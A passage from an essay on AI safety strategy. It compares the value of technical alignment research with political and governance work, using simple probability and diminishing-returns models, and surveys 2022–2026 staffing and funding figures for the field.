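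The need for public support makes this conflict more urgent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. A broader movement will include more people from both of Ngo's groups, so it will need a way to settle their differences.

In the discussion under Ngo's talk, a commenter replies that technical plans should not depend on AI safety becoming a mainstream political cause, because institutions may not keep up if AI starts to improve itself quickly. The commenter still thinks some people should prepare for a world in which politicians do take up the subject.

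A more basic reply is that political work cannot succeed if nobody knows how to align the systems. Parliament could make steam boilers safer by requiring strong ones because engineers knew how to build them, but a law requiring a cure for smallpox would have been useless in 1600. A law requiring companies to build only aligned superintelligence would be just as useless without a method for aligning it.

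This reply works as an objection to laws that require a solution, but not to laws that prevent people from building the system. Inspectors could enforce a limit on training without knowing how to align anything. But the limit might fail, and if it held, it would mostly delay the system's development. Somebody would still have to use that time to find a way to align it.

The same commenter also supports the case for political work by pointing out that if rulers no longer need their citizens, citizens will depend much more on whether the government shares their values. The commenter describes this as the alignment problem again, with people in power in place of AI.

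### Where technical and political work need each other

Dafoe observes that technical and political work are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They are substitutes when progress on one makes the other less urgent. For example, if rival developers agree to move slowly, researchers have more time to find faults, and a less perfect method may be enough.

They are complements when each is worth little without the other. In a simple case:

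chance of safety = chance that a method works × chance that every developer who needs it uses it

Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers find a working method and a 20% chance that every developer uses it. The chance of safety is then 10%. Raising the chance of finding a method by ten points increases the chance of safety to 12%, while raising the chance that every developer uses it by ten points increases it to 15%. If the two starting chances were swapped, research would help more. People should therefore look for the weaker half, and a big success in one half makes work on the other more valuable.

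Developers already have to combine technical and political work when they write a model specification, the document that describes how an AI system should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a system should do if it is instructed to follow both the American Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Lawyers and citizens have to help decide how sure the system must be before it refuses. Alignment researchers then have to make it behave that way in situations it has not encountered before. If other countries could also verify this behavior, they could better judge how much of a threat the system posed, and a treaty would be easier to reach.

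Supervised inspections between rival AI companies would also combine technical and political work. Inspectors would need the technical skill to find risks such as a system escaping from its test environment, and the companies would have to agree to let competitors in. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting such inspections.

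Alignment researchers also have some political power, because companies need their labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to act soon, since they would lose most of this power once AI could do their research.

One kind of work can also undermine the other. Merging all the leading projects into one would end the race between them and give safety researchers more time, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran the merged project. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper treats safety as something institutions have to keep working at. That seems to describe such trade-offs better than the idea that researchers will solve alignment once and then hand over to politicians.

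### Where the money and staff go now

Even if technical work is more valuable on average, the next person or dollar might do more good in politics. The first teams to work on a problem usually take the most promising ideas, so each later team adds less. This is why people choosing between causes care about neglectedness, meaning how little others are already doing.

Suppose that doubling the total amount of one kind of work always halves the value of adding another unit. The best plan is then to divide effort in proportion to the expected gains. With the original numbers in the invented example, 73% should go to technical work and 27% to political work. With the takeover case at 5%, the split becomes 48% to 52%. This change reverses which kind of work ranks first, but it moves only about a quarter of the total effort. Diminishing returns therefore make it less important to choose exactly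 the right historical comparison.

Staff numbers are closer to an even split. In 2025, organisations focused on AI safety had roughly 600 full-time staff on technical work and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical work's share fell from about three quarters to a little over half. These rough estimates miss many university researchers whose departments don't use the label "AI safety". Someone who accepted the example's original numbers would now want more technical researchers, while someone who put the takeover case at 5% would want slightly more people on political work.

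AI companies also employ safety staff, but not many. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Both kinds of work are therefore tiny next to the effort to make AI more capable, and whether the total grows matters more than the choice between them.

Nobody seems to publish a full breakdown of the funding. The closest is *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which lists individual grants and other events up to June 2026. Its figures for governance rise from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. The rise looks steeper than it was because the series starts from a very low year and omits 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. The largest category is building the field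 through funds, fellowships and government programmes, which received about $326 million of the roughly $764 million in listed grants. People trained that way can go into either technical research or governance.

Funding has grown since then. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, is more than six times the 2023 total for technical safety in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, though the two sources count money differently.

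Manifund lists thirteen funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, although some of that money is counted twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of it. Some of the others lean towards politics, such as the Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million and concentrates on international cooperation in Asia and on AI safety and governance in Europe. Schmidt Sciences, with about $20 million, mainly pays for academic research. Most large funders support both technical and political work, so the list doesn't show how much each receives.

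The source of the money also matters. Companies have commercial reasons to fund technical work that makes their products reliable, but few reasons to fund advocacy for laws that restrict them. The OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a campaign for strict regulation would conflict with its financial interests. Independent donors can therefore add more by funding political work than the totals alone suggest. Coefficient Giving seems aware of this risk. When it invests in AI companies, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

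Political work may not be able to absorb much new money quickly. In *The Flood*, Leicht says only a handful of advocacy organisations work on AI safety policy in Washington, and most of them share a narrow set of tactics. Giving so few groups a lot of money at once could look like an attempt to buy influence and so provoke a backlash. Heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. Extra money in politics could therefore do more harm than good, which the formula for diminishing returns does not allow for.

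In technical work, by contrast, Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth depends mainly on how fast it can hire. This makes personal skills a better guide to choosing a career than small differences in expected value. A good mathematician who would make a poor lobbyist should probably work on alignment, even if they think the Industrial Revolution is the better comparison.
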